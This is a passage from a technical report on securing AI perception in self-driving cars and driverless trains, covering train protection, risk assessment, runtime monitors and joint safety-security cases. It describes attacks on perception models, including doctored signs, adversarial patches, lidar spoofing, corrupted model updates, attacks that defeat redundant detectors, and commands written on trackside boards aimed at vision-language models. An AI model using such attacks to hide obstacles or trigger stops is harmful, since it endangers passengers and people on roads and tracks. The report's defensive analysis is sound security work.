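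Chang and colleagues went further. They separated perception from decision-making and added a model that judges whether a visible instruction is reliable. Misleading signs then succeeded about 3 per cent of the time, while the system kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful ones. The defence also uses randomised smoothing, but a new board with different words changes the image far more than that method's guarantee covers, so it is uncertain how the system would cope with signs written to deceive the judging model.

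*Repeat-After-Me* tested simpler defences, such as blurring the image or extracting its text for a separate check. The attack images were made using undefended models, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the defences. Blurring would also be a poor choice for a car that has to read distant signs. Burbano and colleagues tested no defences.

Restricting the model to a short list of manoeuvres keeps strange outputs away from the controls. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super already produces high-level decisions such as yielding, changing lane and stopping, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. An attacker can still make a model choose the wrong manoeuvre, as the CHAI signs did with DriveLM, which also chose from a set of high-level actions. The list therefore helps only if separate software checks whether the chosen manoeuvre is safe at that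 moment. That software would reject "proceed" when lidar detects a pedestrian on the crossing. Waymo's validation layer may do this, but its description includes no results from attacks on it.

Cross-checking with the car's own sensors has faced the most demanding test, an attack with small position shifts designed around the weaknesses of the existing checks. The attack got past them almost every time. Against the newer check, stronger false data moves the reported position more reliably but is easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the attacker or the check would win. Cross-checking also can't confirm a pedestrian whom only the other vehicle can see, which is when cooperative perception is most useful.

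The car can treat unconfirmed reports like speed-limit signs, which on their own can slow it down but not speed it up. The car can slow down gently for a reported pedestrian or a handwritten "road closed" sign, but it should enter a crossing or leave its lane only when its own sensors show that this is safe. It should disregard a warning once those sensors have a clear view of the place and detect nothing there.

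## Securing AI on the railway

On a line with automatic train protection, a doctored speed sign can't make a train go too fast, because the train gets its speed limit from the signalling system instead of a camera. The same system keeps trains apart. But it doesn't detect people, fallen trees or cars on the track, and a driverless train relies on a learned model to detect them.

### What automatic train protection covers

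Trackside equipment detects which sections of track have a train on them. The interlocking, which controls points and signals, locks the points along a route and blocks any other route that would conflict with it. The train then receives a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. Its on-board computer keeps calculating the highest speed v from which it could still stop there. With a for the braking rate and d for the remaining distance,

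v = √(2ad).

For a train braking at 0.7 m/s², the maximum safe speed 500 metres from the end of its authority is 26.5 m/s, or 95 km/h. If the train goes faster, the protection system applies the brakes, whether a person or software is driving. India's Kavach 4.0, for example, prevents trains from passing stop signals and colliding with each other, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson and HBL integrate Kavach 4.0 with 5G SA for railways*. It is certified to safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the strictest of the four levels that railway engineers use.

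A train protection system that runs on separate hardware and accepts no data from the driving model prevents a corrupted model from taking a train past a stop signal or through a bend at twice the speed limit. An attacker can still try to make the train miss an obstacle or stop without reason. Misread signs also matter in shunting yards, where trains move slowly and a sign may indicate that the track is free.

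Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that driverless metros mostly avoid obstacles by using platform doors and secured tracks. Regional trains, however, run on open lines with level crossings.

### Braking distance and detection range

The distance a vehicle needs to stop, leaving out reaction time, is

s = v² / (2a).

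A car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres, while a train braking from 160 km/h at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres and just over a minute. Kageyama notes in *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance* that friction between wheel and rail is low. A train also can't steer around obstacles.

The table also shows how wide a person half a metre across would appear at that distance. It assumes a telephoto camera with a focal length of 10,000 pixels, ten times that of the car camera in the earlier examples.

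| Train's speed | Braking distance at 0.7 m/s² | Width of a person at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 57 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 14 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 6 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 3.5 pixels |

Detecting an obstacle late doesn't help much. A train travelling at 160 km/h that starts braking 500 metres from an obstacle still hits it at almost 130 km/h. Bends, cuttings and bridges often limit the view to less than 500 metres. Human drivers have the same problem, which is why railways rely on fences and barriers to keep people and vehicles off the track.

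A longer detection range improves security as well as safety, because an attacker must hide an obstacle for longer. If the detector can recognise a person at 1,500 metres, a train travelling at 160 km/h has two seconds before it is too late to stop, so the attack only has to work for those two seconds. With a range of 2,000 metres, the attacker would have to keep the obstacle hidden for 13 seconds.

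### Zones, conduits and the unfinished standard

Railway security engineers divide a system into zones (groups of equipment with common security needs) and conduits (the links between them). CENELEC's *Railway applications* (CLC/TS 50701, 2023) is the European specification for this work and guides operators, system integrators and suppliers.

An international standard, IEC 63452, is meant to succeed it. According to DIN's *Railway applications* (2026), the new standard aims to prevent deliberate attacks from reducing a railway's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. The standard's security models come from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. That series defines four security levels, ranging from protection against casual misuse to protection against attacks by states, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility rail cyber-security certified*.

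IEC 63452 is late. Benoliel (2023) expected publication in July 2025. In November 2025, IEC approved the text for registration as a final draft, but DIN was still collecting comments on the German version in summer 2026. *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Nugent, 2026), a September interview with a working group member, describes the standard as still being drafted, although engineers are already trying it out on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros. The catalogue entry for the European version, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), gives a publication date of 15 February 2027.

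The draft covers a system's whole life, from risk assessment to decommissioning, but none of its main chapters is about machine learning. An assessor therefore has to work out how the draft's zones apply to a model that an attacker can deceive from outside.

### A risk assessment for an obstacle detector

A driverless regional train might run at up to 160 km/h and use a learned model to detect obstacles. To assess such a train under the IEC draft, the team first identifies the system and its access points, whereas a TARA for a car starts from one vehicle function. The team then makes an initial assessment, divides the system into zones and conduits, and examines the threats in detail. Finally, the system's owner has to approve the result.

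| Zone | Equipment | Conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Cameras, lidar and the computer that runs the detector | Sends "clear", "obstacle" or "fault" to train control |
| Train control | Automatic train protection, driving computer and brakes | Receives those messages, and movement authorities by radio |
| Passenger services | Wi-Fi and displays | Receives the next stop from train control, and can't send anything back |
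| Control centre | Workstations for remote supervision | Receives video, and can authorise slow movement after a stop |
| Development and depot | Training data and update server | Sends signed models to perception while the train is in the depot |

Light enters the camera without crossing a conduit, so no firewall can filter it. The team should therefore list the camera's field of view as an access point to the perception zone and treat everything in view as untrusted.

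The ratings below are assumptions for the example. The corrupted update gets a higher risk than the hidden obstacle because it affects every train.

| | Hidden obstacle | False obstacle | Corrupted model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The track, at one place | Anywhere within view of the line | The supplier's or operator's servers |
| Result | One train hits a person or vehicle | One train after another stops | Every updated train misses certain obstacles |
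| Impact | Severe | Moderate | Severe, across the fleet |
| Likelihood | Low | High | Low |
| Risk before treatment | Medium | Medium | High |

Someone who can reach the track can already endanger a train without deceiving any model, so the team should ask how much risk the model adds. The best protection against a hidden obstacle is often beside the track. A radar at a level crossing can detect a stranded car and alert the interlocking, which then withholds the movement authority, and the train stops long before its camera could detect the car. Elsewhere, the operator can lower the speed where the view ahead is short. Running at 95 km/h instead of 160 km/h adds about two and a half minutes over 10 kilometres, so an operator can't do this everywhere.

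A false obstacle is much easier to arrange, and its main effect is delay. Suppose a picture beside the line makes every train stop, and each train blocks the section for six minutes while control centre staff check its video. If a train arrives every five minutes, 12 arrive in an hour but only 10 get through, so the queue grows by two trains an hour. Staff should hold the following trains at stations, because passengers stranded in a tunnel or between stations may try to walk out along the track.

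Repeated false alarms can also lead to a collision. After ten at the same place, staff may wave the next train through without looking properly, when there could be a person on the track. Any train released after an alarm should therefore be limited to a low speed. From 20 km/h, it can stop in 22 metres.

A corrupted update is the most serious of the three threats. Signatures, staged releases and rollback protection work on a train much as they do in a car. The train also needs a second detector that uses a different method, and the operator shouldn't update both at once. If either detector can stop the train, a corrupted model that always reports a clear track can't suppress the other detector's warning. A corrupted model can still bring the fleet to a standstill by reporting obstacles everywhere, so the depot needs a clean older version it can install quickly. The automatic train protection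 should have its own update process and signing keys.

### What railway projects have tested

Most research on trustworthy train perception deals with errors that no attacker caused. The German project safe.trAIn, for example, studied how to demonstrate that AI in a driverless regional train is safe, which mainly concerns unintended failures.

Gleirscher and colleagues calculated the risk for GoA 4 freight trains on open lines at up to 120 km/h. They did not assess faster trains because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Their design has three modules, each with one channel that uses conventional image processing and one that uses a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

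If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles independently, a module misses P = 0.04 · 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. With λ for the number of obstacles or badly degraded images per hour, the rate of dangerous misses is

H = λ · P³.

The researchers assume two such events a day, so λ is 2/24 and H is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That is far below their tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. A single module would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times the tolerable rate.

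The result depends almost entirely on independence, and an attacker looks for something that deceives all the channels at once. Let c be the share of obstacles that do this. The rate becomes roughly

H = λ · (P³ + c),

and it stays below 10⁻⁷ only if c is less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about one obstacle in 830,000. The researchers propose testing independence by comparing which pixels each channel relies on. They would do this with images from a database, so a good result says little about an obstacle that someone has designed to fool both channels.

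Their test for blind spots has the same limit. It draws random images until every known type of obstacle has turned up, then estimates how many more draws would reveal a type that the network always misses. An obstacle that an attacker invents later isn't in the database, so no number of draws will find it. The tolerable rate may also be too high for a regional train, because the researchers justify it on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people.

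*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes a runtime monitor for shunting signs, built as part of the German project KI-LOK. An object detection model finds a sign and passes the image and the sign's position and class to the monitor. The monitor uses conventional image processing to look for two half-circles of similar size at the expected angle: 0 degrees for "stop", 45 for "track free" and 90 for another sign that permits movement. If it can't find them, it rejects the detection.

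The researchers tested three sizes of the model on 28,283 generated images with noise, blur, scaling and changes in brightness.

| Model | False detections without the monitor | With the monitor | Signs found without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (3.2 million weights) | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small (11.2 million) | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium (25.9 million) | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

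Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem. The word "certified" refers to the architecture, in which engineers would need to verify only the small monitor, not the neural network. The prototype had not yet been verified.

The monitor can only reject detections, so it cannot find signs that the model missed, and it also rejects some correct detections. Rejecting a real "track free" sign only delays the train, but rejecting a real "stop" sign could be dangerous. Designers should therefore require the check only for signs that permit movement.

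Roßbach and Leuschel didn't include an attacker. Their monitor would probably reject many adversarial patches, because a pattern that looks like a sign only to a neural network won't usually contain two half-circles. But the monitor would accept a well-made fake sign.

The public datasets also lack deliberate attacks. According to *RailVQA* (2026), OSDaR23 contains recordings from several types of sensor and advanced research on combining them to detect obstacles. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) adds standard tests for five tasks, none of which involves an attacker. The tasks include detecting objects, tracking them and finding the rails, which is needed to tell whether a person is on the train's own track or the next one.

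Detection range is another gap. *SynRailObs* (2025) trains detectors on synthetic images of obstacles, then tests them on an 80-metre site with people, rocks, branches and parcels in artificial rain and smog. A train that first detects an obstacle 80 metres away can stop in time only if it is travelling at 38 km/h or less.

*RailVQA* tests vision-language models for automatic train operation. A railway that used such a model to drive trains would also have to guard against commands written on trackside boards.

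### Attacks on railway models

Direct attack experiments on railway models are rare. *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models that find the rails in an image against simulated rain, snow and fog and against deliberate attacks, since both can cause missed or false detections. If such an attack worked on a train, the software might misjudge which track a person is on. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that railways need proof of robustness and gives an example of an attack on a model that classifies signals.

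No published experiment appears to have deceived the perception system of a train in service, so the best evidence comes from cars. Railway researchers use many of the same networks, and the mathematics of an evasion attack doesn't depend on the vehicle. Patches made for one street-scene model barely affected others, but Shekhar and colleagues found that they caused errors in that model even in parts of the image they didn't cover. A poster beside the line could in principle change how a model labels the track.

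Some railway conditions favour an attacker. Every train passes a given point along the same line and at much the same angle, often at a timetabled time. An adversarial pattern also needs to work over a smaller range of image sizes. As a train approaches an object from 2,000 metres to the last point at which it can stop in time, the object's image grows by a factor of only 1.4, while a road sign's image grows tenfold as a car approaches from 50 metres to 5.

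Distance makes attacks on trains harder. At 1,411 metres, a pattern one metre wide covers only seven pixels with the telephoto camera described above, which leaves little room for detail. The lidar attack described earlier could target a car from 110 metres. A train at 160 km/h would have to start braking 1,300 metres before coming within that range, so hiding an obstacle from its lidar would make little difference. An attacker could more realistically use the same equipment to create false obstacles, because a train will brake for an obstacle even if it appears too close for the train to stop in time.

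It is reasonable to assume that railway models have the same weaknesses as those in cars, but attack success rates from road tests don't apply to trains. Hiding an obstacle is probably easier at low speed, for instance in a shunting yard, than at high speed.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* favours certified defences, including one that limits how strongly a network can react to a change in its input. If no class score can change by more than K times the size of the change, and the winning class leads by a margin m, the answer is safe against every change smaller than

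m / (2K).

With a margin of 4 and K = 2, that limit is 1. If the best available attack needs a change of size 1.6, the true limit lies between 1 and 1.6. An assessor then has a guarantee and knows that it understates the true limit by at most 0.6. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee covers small changes to the image, but not an obstacle hidden behind a large poster.

### AI away from the cab

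Railways also use AI for maintenance, traffic control and station surveillance. Published attacks on these services are hard to find, so the consequences of an attack described below are inferred from what each service does.

| Service | What false data could cause | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Track defect detection | A crack stays in the rail, or a sound line closes | An inspector, possibly months later |
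| Wheel defect detection | A damaged wheel stays in use, or too many trains go to the workshop | Workshop staff at the next inspection, or at once if there are too many false alarms |
| Delay prediction | Passengers miss connections, and controllers hold the wrong trains | Passengers and controllers, usually within minutes |
| Traffic management | Trains run in a poor order and block each other | Dispatchers, as queues form |
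| Station cameras | Staff miss a crowded platform or a person on the track, or clear a station for nothing | Staff on the platform, if there are any |

In traffic management, the interlocking limits the damage an attack can do. If a deceived model requests two conflicting routes, the interlocking won't set both. But a delay at one junction can still spread across a region, and an attacker who wants disruption may find it easier to cause such a delay than to stop trains one at a time.

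False maintenance data is made more dangerous by the delay before anyone sees its effect. Help Net Security's *Where IT meets OT and railway cybersecurity gets harder* (2026), an interview with Jorge Aldegunde of the assurance company DNV, describes how maintenance based on sensor data has turned isolated equipment into a constant source of data. An attacker who changes that data could suppress a warning without going near a train.

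Operators can contain much of this risk by allowing the model to bring an inspection forward but not to postpone one. If a wheel has a fixed inspection every 30 days, a warning can stay suppressed for at most 30 days. The operator gives up some of the savings that made the model attractive, but can recover part of them by accepting a longer interval only when a second sensor, such as a trackside scale that measures the force of each wheel, supports the model's result.

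*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, finds that practical use of deep-learning models for anomaly detection is still limited, despite the amount of research on them. De Donato, whose thesis covers unknown objects on the track and maintenance of level crossings, had to work around a lack of suitable datasets. When data is this scarce, a developer may be tempted to accept outside recordings without checking where they came from.

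### Old equipment and open tracks

Trains and signalling equipment often stay in use for 30 years or more, much longer than the computers and software that run a learned model. Over that time, researchers will publish new attacks, the chip maker will stop supporting the hardware, and the operator will replace cameras. A new camera whose images differ in colour or sharpness can change the model's accuracy, so engineers have to repeat the tests even if the model is the same.

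The operator should plan for several generations of perception computer over a train's life. The contract should give the operator access to the training data, labels and tools, or guarantee that someone will maintain them. Otherwise it may have no way to retrain a model with a known weakness. The IEC draft includes requirements for equipment whose security support has ended, and an annex on older systems recommends separating networks, monitoring them and regularly inspecting installations.

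Taking a line out of service for an urgent update is rarely practical. In the Help Net Security interview, Aldegunde recommends first finding out whether an attacker can exploit the weakness, then weighing how likely an attack is and how serious its effects would be. If an update exists, the operator installs it during planned maintenance. If not, the operator can isolate the equipment, monitor it or restrict operations. Isolating the network would not stop a published pattern from deceiving a detector, so the operator would have to reduce speed or put a driver back in the cab until a new model is ready.

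In Nugent's interview, Aldegunde expects a successful attack on a GoA 4 system to be much more severe than one on a train with a driver, partly because a GoA 4 train may not have a cab with a trained driver available.

Railways are too long to guard in full. The world's lines total nearly 930,000 kilometres, according to *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, and in 2020 the European Union recorded 798 major accidents involving unauthorised people on the track. An attacker can therefore easily reach signs, cabinets and the trackside. Locks and alarms protect the cabinets, but they do not prevent an attacker from altering what is visible from the train.

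The fixed route gives the operator one advantage over a car maker. Each train films the same places as the one before it, so software can compare the two recordings and flag a new poster, a moved sign or an unfamiliar object. Shadows, snow and legitimate track work will cause false alarms, and the comparison can't protect the first train to pass the change. But if trains run every five minutes, staff could learn of a suspicious pattern within minutes and warn the trains that follow.

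## Joining security work with safety work

A car that passes a school at 80 km/h is equally dangerous whether a faulty chip, low sun or a strip of tape on a sign made it speed up. Manufacturers usually assign these causes to different teams, which follow different standards. As a result, some hazards can end up with no team responsible for them, and a measure that one team adds can undo another team's work.

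### What each discipline covers

Functional safety is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers random hardware failures and design mistakes, such as programming errors. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns systems that have no fault but can't cope with a situation. Its standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Foreseeable misuse includes a driver no longer watching the road because the car seems to manage alone. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, such as someone taping over a sign.

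ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends both safety standards to AI. The table shows how the same error, a 30 speed limit sign read or stored as 80, could concern each discipline.

| Discipline | Cause of the error | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (ISO 26262) | A memory fault changes the stored limit | Store the limit twice and compare the copies |
| SOTIF (ISO 21448) | The camera works, but low sun hides part of the "3" | Test in low sun, and ignore unclear readings |
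| AI safety (ISO/PAS 8800) | The training set contained too few worn signs | Add images, and set a maximum error rate for worn signs |
| Security (ISO/SAE 21434) | Someone alters the sign | Don't let a sign alone raise the car's speed |

Not every function needs all four standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the model has no complex sensors. A sign reader has a camera, so it also needs ISO 21448.

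Standards bodies also separate safety work from security work. Schoitsch (2022), in *Deliverable Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, lists one ISO working group for functional safety and SOTIF, and others for AI safety, cybersecurity and automated driving.

For railways, EN 50126 describes how to manage reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over a system's life. EN 50129 specifies the evidence a supplier must present before a railway accepts a safety-related signalling system. Its new edition, BSI's *Railway Application — Communication, signalling and processing system* (2026), adds guidance on cybersecurity and warns that cyberattacks can affect safety, but leaves the security requirements to other standards, such as CLC/TS 50701. Conflicting national standards, including the 2018 edition, can stay in force until May 2029.

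### ISO/PAS 8800 and deliberate attack

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI elements. A model that reads a taped 30 sign as 80 has given an insufficient output, whether or not an attacker applied the tape. Developers can therefore use the specification to make a model more robust. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data among the measures the specification recommends.

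But the specification's stated scope doesn't mention attackers. No clause or annex title mentions security or attacks, and the table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. The specification also leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. A developer who follows it still needs a TARA (the threat analysis and risk assessment described earlier) to find out who could attack the model and how easily. ISO lists the specification as due for revision.

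ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving at levels 3 and 4, may narrow this gap. According to Simkin (2021), the draft outlined cybersecurity considerations at every step. The standard was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) reports that two general standards on the security of AI systems, one European and one international, were at an early stage in August 2025.

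### One hazard, two analyses

If the speed-limit reader from the earlier example is used in a driverless car, the safety team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the ISO 26262 procedure for unintended harm. The team describes a hazardous event in which the car accelerates from 30 to 80 km/h past a school while children are crossing. It then rates the event in three ways.

Severity gets the highest rating, S3, because a child hit at that speed would probably die. Exposure measures how often the car is in such a situation. If it spends less than 1 per cent of its driving time passing schools with children about, the rating is E2 on a scale that ends at E4. Controllability also gets the worst rating, C3, because nobody in the car can brake.

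Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the function. Adding the numbers in the three ratings reproduces the standard's table: a sum of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Here, 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so the event is ASIL B. If a supervising driver could nearly always brake in time, controllability might be C2 and the result ASIL A.

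The team turns the event into a safety goal, for instance that the car must never pass a school at more than 10 km/h above the limit. It also estimates the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. A car that starts at the limit and accelerates at 2 m/s² is 10 km/h too fast after 1.4 seconds. Estimating this interval is one of the tasks in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on real industrial hazard analyses.

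The security team starts with the same injured child. Its impact scale for safety comes from ISO 26262, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains, so it rates the impact as severe. But a TARA has no exposure rating, because an attacker can choose the time and place, for example by putting the tape on the sign outside the school just before lessons start. If the safety team rated exposure at E4, its sum would be 10 and the result ASIL D. ISO 26262 doesn't assign ASILs to attacks, but the calculation shows how much the hazard's moderate rating depends on chance. In the TARA, the copied doctored sign gets a risk value of 5, the highest possible.

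The hazard is in the lower half of one list and at the top of the other, so a manager who compared only the results might conclude that one team had made a mistake.

Pavlitska and colleagues ran both procedures on a camera perception system and found a similar difference. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, had a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can deliberately produce the odd objects that cause them. Poor robustness was a serious problem in both analyses.

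### What the teams have to exchange

The teams can only use each other's work if specific results pass between them.

| From | Result | What the other team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Hazards and their severity | Looks for attacks that could cause each one |
| Safety | Time limits, such as the 1.4 seconds | Makes sure that its checks finish in time |
| Safety | Safe states, and what triggers them | Checks whether an attacker could trigger them |
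| Safety | Calculations that assume independent failures | Looks for one attack that defeats both parts |
| Security | Attack paths that end in a hazard | Checks whether existing measures interrupt them |
| Security | Delays and false alarms from new controls | Adds them to the hazard analysis |
| Security | Weaknesses found after the car is on sale | Reviews every safety claim they affect |

The teams can hold most of these exchanges at fixed points: when they define the item, when they have finished their ratings, and before each release. They need to share newly discovered weaknesses immediately, without waiting for the next meeting.

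Someone also has to divide the acceptable risk for the whole car among its parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that this has been done and that the AI component already has a target error rate. The paper argues that no such breakdown exists for level 3 systems. Without one, the developer of the sign reader doesn't know how many misread signs are acceptable, even leaving attacks aside.

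When the security and safety teams disagree, a named person responsible for the whole vehicle function should decide, because each team tends to give more weight to the risk it has measured. This person should record the rejected option and the reason, and someone else should do the independent assessment. EN 50129 similarly leaves it mostly open who does the work, provided that the roles stay independent.

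### Why multiplying probabilities can fail

Safety engineers often combine two components so that a failure of one does no harm. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that B misses a pedestrian whom A has already missed. If the detectors fail independently, that is still 1 in 1,000, and together they miss one pedestrian in a million.

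Suppose an attacker has a pattern that deceives detector A 80 per cent of the time and, in half of those cases, also deceives detector B. Both detectors then miss the pedestrian 40 per cent of the time, so the second detector has only halved the attacker's success rate. If every further detector halved it again, the manufacturer would need 21 detectors to bring it back below one in a million.

The attack doesn't have to be common to dominate the result. With q for the share of pedestrians whom an attacker hides in this way, the overall probability of a miss is

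(1 − q) · 0.000001 + q · 0.4.

It doubles when q is about one in 400,000. No test fleet can measure q, since it depends on what people decide to do.

The conditional probability of one half also depends on the attack. Some of the attacks described earlier hardly transferred between models, while others deceived a camera and a lidar together. To estimate the figure, testers have to attack both detectors at once, and their estimate may be too low if a stronger attack exists than the ones they tried.

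*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental changes. A 16-bit checksum misses about one random error in 65,536. But an attacker can calculate a new checksum for the altered message, so the receiver misses every such change. A message authentication code, described earlier, prevents this.

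ISO 26262 lets a team meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B components if they are sufficiently independent. The team can keep that argument for faults, but it needs separate evidence for attacks. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) models the dependence between risks directly, using copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions into one. A copula can describe how strongly two risks are linked, but the modeler still has to supply that strength, and there is little data for new attacks.

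### Where safety and security conflict

Some measures improve security but weaken safety, or the reverse. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) mentions a method that detects such conflicts automatically, though people still have to resolve them. The method combines a US guide to security risks with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation.

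Stopping is the usual safe state for a car whose sensors are no longer reliable. If a light or a printed pattern can make the sensors give conflicting readings, an attacker can use it to stop the car in a motorway lane. Suppose that ignoring a real failure is ten times as dangerous as stopping unnecessarily. Stopping is then the safer choice as long as more than one alarm in 11 is real. If an attacker causes 20 false alarms for every real one, only one alarm in 21 is real, and continuing to drive becomes the safer choice.

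The usual answer is a graded response. The car first slows down and increases its distance from the vehicle ahead, then leaves the road at the next safe place, and stops in its lane only if it can't steer or see at all. However, a car with a real failure then keeps moving for longer, and engineers have to develop and test several safe states instead of one. The sign reader is easier to handle, because the car can keep to the lower speed limit without stopping.

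A security patch may be quick to write, but changing safety-related software means repeating tests and reviewing the safety argument, which can take months. Attackers keep working in the meantime. In the earlier example, a doctored sign caused about four misreadings a day, which would add up to about 240 over a 60-day reassessment.

Manufacturers can assess a few restrictions in advance, such as switching off sign reading or ignoring any limit above the one on the map. If they can send out a restriction within two days, the same sign causes about eight misreadings, and engineers have time to assess the full correction. Drivers lose a function for those weeks. The remote switch also becomes a target, because an attacker who controls it could disable the function in every car. The switch should therefore only make the car more cautious, and it needs the same signature checks as an update.

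**Encryption and time limits.** Suppose the brake computer must receive a command every 10 milliseconds, and software encryption takes 3 milliseconds at each end. Only 4 milliseconds remain for everything else, so a busy processor could miss the deadline and the brake computer would treat the command as lost. The delay itself hardly matters, since a car at 100 km/h travels 17 centimetres in the 6 milliseconds that encryption takes.

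A braking command isn't secret, so the designer can authenticate it without encrypting it, and a dedicated chip can do the calculation much faster. The chip costs money, and without encryption anyone on the network can read the commands. Authentication also means that if a workshop installs a replacement computer with the wrong cryptographic key, the brake computer will reject genuine commands. The car must detect this before it drives off, and the brake pedal has to work without any cryptographic key.

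Assessors, researchers and the public can judge a safety claim better if they see the test results. But a list of the patterns that caused the model to make errors is also useful to an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff point out that transparency for the sake of safety can reveal a model's weaknesses.

A manufacturer can publish its claims, test methods and overall results, and give the patterns and weights only to an assessor who is bound to secrecy. The manufacturer can release the patterns once every car has the correction. Until then, outside researchers can't check whether the tests were sound, and the public has to trust the assessor.

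Adversarial training creates a similar conflict because it makes the model more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. Only someone with authority over the whole function can weigh the risk of a rare attack against errors that happen every day.

### Monitors and limits on commands

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a model's outputs during operation and can reject them. It should be simple enough for engineers to verify, like the train-sign monitor described earlier.

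A bounded command goes further by limiting what the car can do even if the monitor accepts the output. For the speed controller, with v for speed, a for the permitted acceleration and Δt for the time between commands, the rule could be

v_out = min(v_request, v_map, v_now + a · Δt).

The second term is the map rule described earlier. The last term limits acceleration, which helps if the map contains no speed limit. At 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the car takes 5.6 seconds rather than 1.4 to exceed the correct speed by 10 km/h, which gives a supervising driver more time to intervene. In a driverless car, slower acceleration only delays the problem, so the car should keep its previous speed limit until it finds better evidence.

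Braking is harder to limit. A cap on deceleration would prevent a false sign from causing an emergency stop, but it would also stop the car from braking fully for a child. The designer can restrict full braking to cases where radar or lidar also detects an object, but the car would then brake too gently for any child those sensors miss.

The monitor must use information that an attacker can't change along with the model's input. A map meets that condition if the attacker puts tape on a sign, but not if the attacker breaks into the map server. A monitor also can't catch an error that looks reasonable. If the map wrongly shows a limit of 50 outside a school and the camera misreads the 30 sign as 50, the monitor lets the car drive at 50.

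An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists architectural redundancy and monitoring of the surroundings among the measures for AI systems. Redundancy works better against attacks if the second component uses a different kind of evidence, because two neural networks that process the same image can share a weakness that a comparison with a map doesn't have.

### A joint assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Safety engineers write a safety case, and ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a cybersecurity case. If the two remain separate, the safety case may rest on an assumption that the cybersecurity case contradicts.

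A joint safety and security case for the sign reader could begin with the claim that no fault, design limit or attack will make the car pass a school dangerously fast. The table gives supporting claims, with evidence for and against each. The test results are what a manufacturer might aim to show, not measurements from a real car.

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sign alone can't make the car exceed the map's limit | Verified monitor code, and simulated approaches to doctored signs | Some roads have no limit in the map |
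| The map's limit outside schools is correct | Signed map data, and a survey of school streets | Roadworks and new limits make maps out of date |
| The monitor acts within 1.4 seconds | Timing tests under full processor load | An attacker may find an input that causes a heavier load |
| An intruder can't switch the monitor off | A separate processor, signed updates and a penetration test | Researchers have extracted keys from driving computers on sale |
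| Provoking the fallback does little harm | Track tests of gentle slowing in traffic | Drivers behind may follow too closely |

The counter-evidence keeps the team from overstating the case. Each piece of it needs an owner and a condition under which the claim no longer holds. For example, the fourth claim fails if researchers publish an attack on the monitor's processor. By then, the team should already know whether the car can continue to use the function.

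ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example assurance argument, which in the draft marks the points where a team has to justify its confidence in an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. These points are good places for the security team's objections. EN 50129 has a clause on dependencies between safety cases, so railway engineers are used to arguments that rely on other people's arguments.

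### One process or two

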